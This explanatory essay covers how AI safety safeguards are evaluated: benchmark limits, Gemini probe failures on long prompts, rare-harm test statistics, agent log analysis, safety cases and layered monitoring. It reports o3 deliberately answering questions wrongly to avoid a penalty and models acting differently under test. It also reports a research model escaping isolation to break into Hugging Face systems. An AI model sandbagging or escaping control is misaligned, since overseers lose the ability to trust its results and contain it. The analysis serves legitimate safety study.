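Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. The developers said that benchmarks should measure progress, allow comparisons between models and hold companies to account. But by their own account, they did not use published benchmarks when they evaluated deployed systems. Those in industry relied on internal tests, attempts to break the system, user logs and feedback, which they could keep updating.

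The developers also rarely learned what happened to their benchmarks after publication. One said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used." They knew benchmarks go out of date as language changes, as models train on the published questions, and as top models all reach similar scores. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had no plans to, mainly because updating takes time and money and brings little reward.

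Five interviews can show that some developers see a gap between what benchmarks are for and how people use them, but not how common that view is. Even if the five were a random sample and all agreed on some point, up to 45% of developers could still disagree, by the same formula that applies to a perfect record of wins. Li and colleagues found them mainly through their own professional contacts and social media, so the sample wasn't random. The interviews also record what the developers said about their work, which may differ from what they do.

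## From tested settings to deployed systems

A forecast based on tested settings holds for a new one only if the new one is exchangeable with them. A deployed product usually isn't, because its developer can name several differences before launch. Developers fit a probe or steering direction to one model's activations, so they have to rebuild it when they switch to a newer model, and the old test results describe a different version. Real requests also differ from test prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot requests. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may be closer to actual misuse. A safeguard also changes the requests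 it will receive, because people who want harmful help can change their requests once it blocks them.

Even a perfect test record puts no limit on how often a safeguard could fail in deployment unless the test prompts are linked in some way to the real ones. If no test prompt is longer than a page, for example, the safeguard could pass every test and fail on every longer prompt. Google DeepMind's researchers encountered something close to this when they built probes for Gemini.

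### Gemini's probes and long prompts

The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them on short prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so they also tested the probes on harmful requests placed among huge amounts of code.

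| Classifier | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| One "MultiMax" probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
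| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. If harmful tokens score +5 and all others score −1, a prompt with 100 of each averages +2, but adding 900,000 tokens of code brings the average down to almost −1. The attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but the code can still outweigh them. The rolling-means probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which extra code elsewhere can't lower. MultiMax probes use the highest-scoring single tokens. In a million harmless tokens, a few will probably score high by chance, which may be why one of these probes flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

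The attention probe's miss rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than the rolling-means probe's on short prompts and 85 points higher on long ones. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed the larger gap.

The combined error hides most of the gap too. The researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because almost all real requests are harmless. So although the attention probe misses nearly nine in ten long harmful prompts, its combined error is less than one point worse than the rolling-means probe's.

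No design won on every test. The rolling-means probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns. Another probe missed only 5% of these but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The researchers chose the rolling-means probe for further experiments because it still outperformed the older designs when they resampled the results of 100 training runs. (They also write that a related probe beat every language model they tested, but in their results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower combined error than any probe.) The findings informed the probes that Google later deployed in Gemini.

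### Why live errors are hard to count

Test figures can mislead even if a probe works equally well in deployment, because harmful requests are much rarer there than in tests. Suppose one live request in 10,000 is harmful, and the rolling-means probe has the same error rates as it had on short prompts, missing 8.6% of harmful requests and flagging 0.7% of ordinary ones. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and ordinary requests, 99% of its flags would be correct. In a million live requests, it would catch 91 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 7,000 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct.

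Reviewers can discover this by reading the flagged requests. The nine harmful requests that the probe missed are much harder to find because they are among 993,000 unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would have only about an 8% chance of including any of them. If a developer reports few confirmed failures in live use, that may only be because the review was unlikely to find them.

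For AI agents, part of the answer is to read the logs, which record each step an agent takes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied hundreds of logs and compared what they found with reports from several evaluation groups. They distinguish three ways in which a benchmark score can mislead a deployer:

- **The score may misstate what the agent can do.** Some agents found the answers online. Others failed because of broken tools, which accounted for half or more of the failures in some evaluations.
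- **The ability may not carry over to real work.** In one study, about half of the programming solutions that passed a benchmark's tests were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept.
- **The agent may do damage along the way.** Some customer-service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount.

An agent with a broken tool may fail to complete a harmful task because of the fault, and researchers may wrongly credit the safety technique they are testing. When the developer repairs the tool for release, the apparent protection disappears. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would be penalized. If a model behaves better during tests, the results from every tested setting will make it look safer than it is.

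Kirgis and colleagues point out that the amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, so a search for such cases should above all avoid missing any. But to show that deletions are rare, a developer needs to know how many tasks the search covered and how many deletions it would have caught.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

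The worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test of ordinary size. Kaur calculates how much a clean result, meaning one with no harmful outputs, can prove. Suppose a model produces some harm either at rate $p$ or at half that rate. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the higher rate is the true one are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

This factor is 0.77 for a rate of one in 1,000 and 520 prompts, the number in a widely used test set called AdvBench. Someone who thought both rates equally likely before the test would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%.

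Kaur proves that this problem has a definite boundary. If the largest affordable test has $N$ independent prompts, a clean result can reduce the odds by a factor of $F$ only if the higher rate is above roughly

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2\ln F}{N}$$

A clean result on 100,000 prompts can halve the odds only for harms that occur more often than about once in 72,000 prompts. For rarer harms, 100,000 prompts are too few, however varied they are. The table gives the number of prompts needed for several standards of evidence.

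| What a clean result would establish | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

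The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That meets every standard in the table for harms that occur once in 100 prompts, but only the weakest for harms that occur once in 1,000, and none for rarer ones. The requirements for shifting the odds are strict partly because the calculation assumes that the safer model still does harm half as often as the other model. If the safer model never did harm, about half as many prompts would be enough. But test writers often produce many prompts from one template, so the effective number of prompts can be much smaller than the total.

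Comparing two techniques takes more data still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, researchers need about 3,700 prompts for each technique. In the constructed example, that drop would be a gain of half a point, far too small to detect when the standard error is 2 points.

Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team would find the harm 90% of the time in a dangerous model but only 10% of the time in an acceptable one. If the team tries once and finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With fixed prompts and a harm rate of one in 1,000, an equally strong result would take about 4,400 prompts. This calculation depends on the 90% figure, which testers can measure on a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report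 how often their testers succeed. The team's whole effort counts as one trial, even if it tries a hundred prompts, because each attempt builds on the last.

Kaur also shows that a developer's report can omit the figure a deployer needs. Anthropic sampled five replies from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and found a harmful reply to four of the prompts, which implies a true rate of between 0.3% and 3.1% of similar prompts. It did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. The rate per reply is the one that matters to users, because they receive individual replies.

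### Whether to deploy A

The evidence in the constructed example does not settle whether to replace the baseline with A, because that also depends on how bad a loss would be. Suppose the deployer knows nothing about the next setting. The meta-analysis of all ten results gives an average effect of 4 points and, for a new setting, a standard deviation $\sigma$ of $\sqrt{18} = 4.24$. If the effect follows a normal curve, A has about a 17% chance of doing worse than the baseline there. (The wider-tailed curve behind the prediction interval puts this at 19%.)

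The size of the possible losses matters as well as their probability. Let $G$ be the expected gain if we count every loss as zero, and $L$ the expected loss if we count every gain as zero. For a normal curve with mean $\mu$,

$$G = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) = 4.39, \qquad L = G - \mu = 0.39$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given value and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that value. If a point lost counts $w$ times as much as a point gained, A is the better choice as long as $G > wL$, which holds for $w$ below about 11. With the wider-tailed curve, the limit falls to about 8.

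If one more harmful output is exactly as bad as one fewer is good, $w$ is 1 and A wins easily. A deployer may still use a higher weight, for instance because customers have relied on the existing protection or because the settings where A fails involve worse kinds of harm.

The limit of 11 also depends on treating all ten settings as one group. A deployer who thinks that modality explains A's two losses should expect a gain of about 6 points if the next setting is text and a loss of about 4 if it involves images. If $v$ is the chance that it involves images, A is the better choice when

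$$6(1-v) > 4vw$$

| Chance that the next setting involves images | A is the better choice if $w$ is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5 |
| 10% | 13.5 |
| 20% | 6 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 100% | no positive value |

Two of the ten tested settings involve images. If the deployer therefore puts the chance that the next setting involves images at 20%, the limit is 6, roughly half of what the single curve gives. Both calculations use the same data and the same average effect of 4, but the single curve underestimates the expected loss, at 0.39 points compared with 0.8. Someone who counts a lost point eight or ten times as heavily as a gained one would deploy under the single curve but not under the other calculation.

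If the deployer knows that the next setting involves images, the evidence favors the baseline over A. Taken at face value, the two vision-language results imply that A has about an 8% chance of doing better than the baseline in another such setting. Two results are too few to make that figure reliable, but they give no reason to switch to A. The deployer should keep the baseline for images at least until new tests show that A does better.

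Kaur applies the same reasoning to how much testing a release needs. A regulator might consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and start with even odds that the model is unsafe. The test then has to reduce those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts without a harmful result if the harm occurs once in 100 prompts, and 92,097 if it occurs once in 10,000.

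### What a safety case should state

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

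OpenAI described its current safeguards two months later in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes the three stages through which a model passes:

| Stage | Where the model runs | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, classifiers and monitoring |
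| Public release | Products for individuals and organizations | Training the model to behave as intended, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The reviews are needed because good results at one stage don't justify moving to the next. For example, a model that has behaved well in isolation has had no chance to misuse company messages.

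A safety case for a single technique should be just as specific about where its evidence applies. It should state the population of settings, the worst result and the fallback, meaning what the deployer will do if the technique fails or the product changes. For A, it might read as follows:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Population | Text requests of the kinds tested in L1 to L8. The case does not cover images or audio. |
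| Expected effect | 4 to 8 more harmful outputs prevented per hundred prompts than with the baseline |
| Worst result | 6 points worse than the baseline, in V2. Allowing for measurement error, the true loss there could be about 10 points. |
| Rare harms | The number of independent prompts for each kind of harm, the number of harmful outputs, and the highest rate consistent with them |
| Fallback | The baseline handles every request that contains an image. It takes over text requests too if A does worse than the baseline in any new text setting. |

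The case should include the worst result, even though it comes from outside the population, because it shows what could happen if someone later used A for images. The rule for text is strict but should rarely cause a false alarm. If A's true gain is about 6 points in every text setting, new tests with the same precision would show a loss by chance about once in 740 times.

Each of these statements could turn out to be wrong, and outsiders could check them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who contributed to an investigation by the evaluation group METR of a security incident at OpenAI, argues that most companies' claims, by contrast, are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. For the risk that people lose control of AI, she thinks it is too early to concentrate on checking structured arguments, because there are no settled ways to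 measure the risk. She would rather have companies and outside investigators publish far more of the underlying evidence. For a narrower claim such as A's, a deployer can publish both the argument and the ten results.

### When weak evidence might be enough

One objection to these standards is that deployers often have to act before good evidence exists, and an uncertain safeguard may be much better than none. Suppose the baseline prevents 15 harmful outputs per hundred prompts in every setting, compared with no safeguard. Then A prevents 9 even in V2, its worst setting. A deployer with no other safeguard should therefore use A for both text and images, but one that already has the baseline should not use A for images.

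The argument is weaker for techniques that can leave a system less safe than it would be with no safeguard. In Wang and colleagues' steering experiments, both AlphaSteer and AdaSteer made Qwen3-8B more vulnerable to jailbreaks than it was without steering. A probe that only passes suspicious requests to a reviewer can't change the model's replies, so it is safer to try on weak evidence, as long as it doesn't overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. The deployer should also check whether the real alternative is launching without a safeguard. It may be able to delay the launch or leave out image inputs until tests are complete. If it would launch only because it has the safeguard, it should compare launching with the safeguard to not launching.

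Another objection is that no single safeguard has to be reliable if a system uses several. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But if both filters miss the same requests, 10% still get through.

The Gemini results show that this protection can disappear when long prompts weaken both classifiers. On short harmful prompts, the attention probe missed 10.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller language model used as a classifier, missed 11.4%. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% would get past both. On long harmful prompts, the probe missed 87.9% and Flash-Lite missed 55.4%, so between 43% and 55% would get past both, however much their misses overlapped.

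How the layers are connected also matters. In a cascade, a probe decides the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. The researchers found that a cascade of their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. But if the probe confidently treats a long harmful prompt as harmless, the cascade fails even when the language model would have caught it, because the prompt never reaches the language model.

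Layers are more useful when they work in different ways, as two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 suggest. In July, a research model got around the controls meant to isolate it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned from this that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models, and now monitors most uses of them. In September, a model in training again gained limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running for hours before OpenAI stopped it.

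Monitoring caught a failure of isolation, but people were slow to act on the warning. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That control would not have helped while people were still deciding what to do, but the system now also stops a job automatically when it detects internet access. One success can't show how often monitoring would work. To measure that, a developer has to run all the layers on the same cases, including long prompts and other conditions likely to weaken several layers at once, and count the failures that get past every layer.
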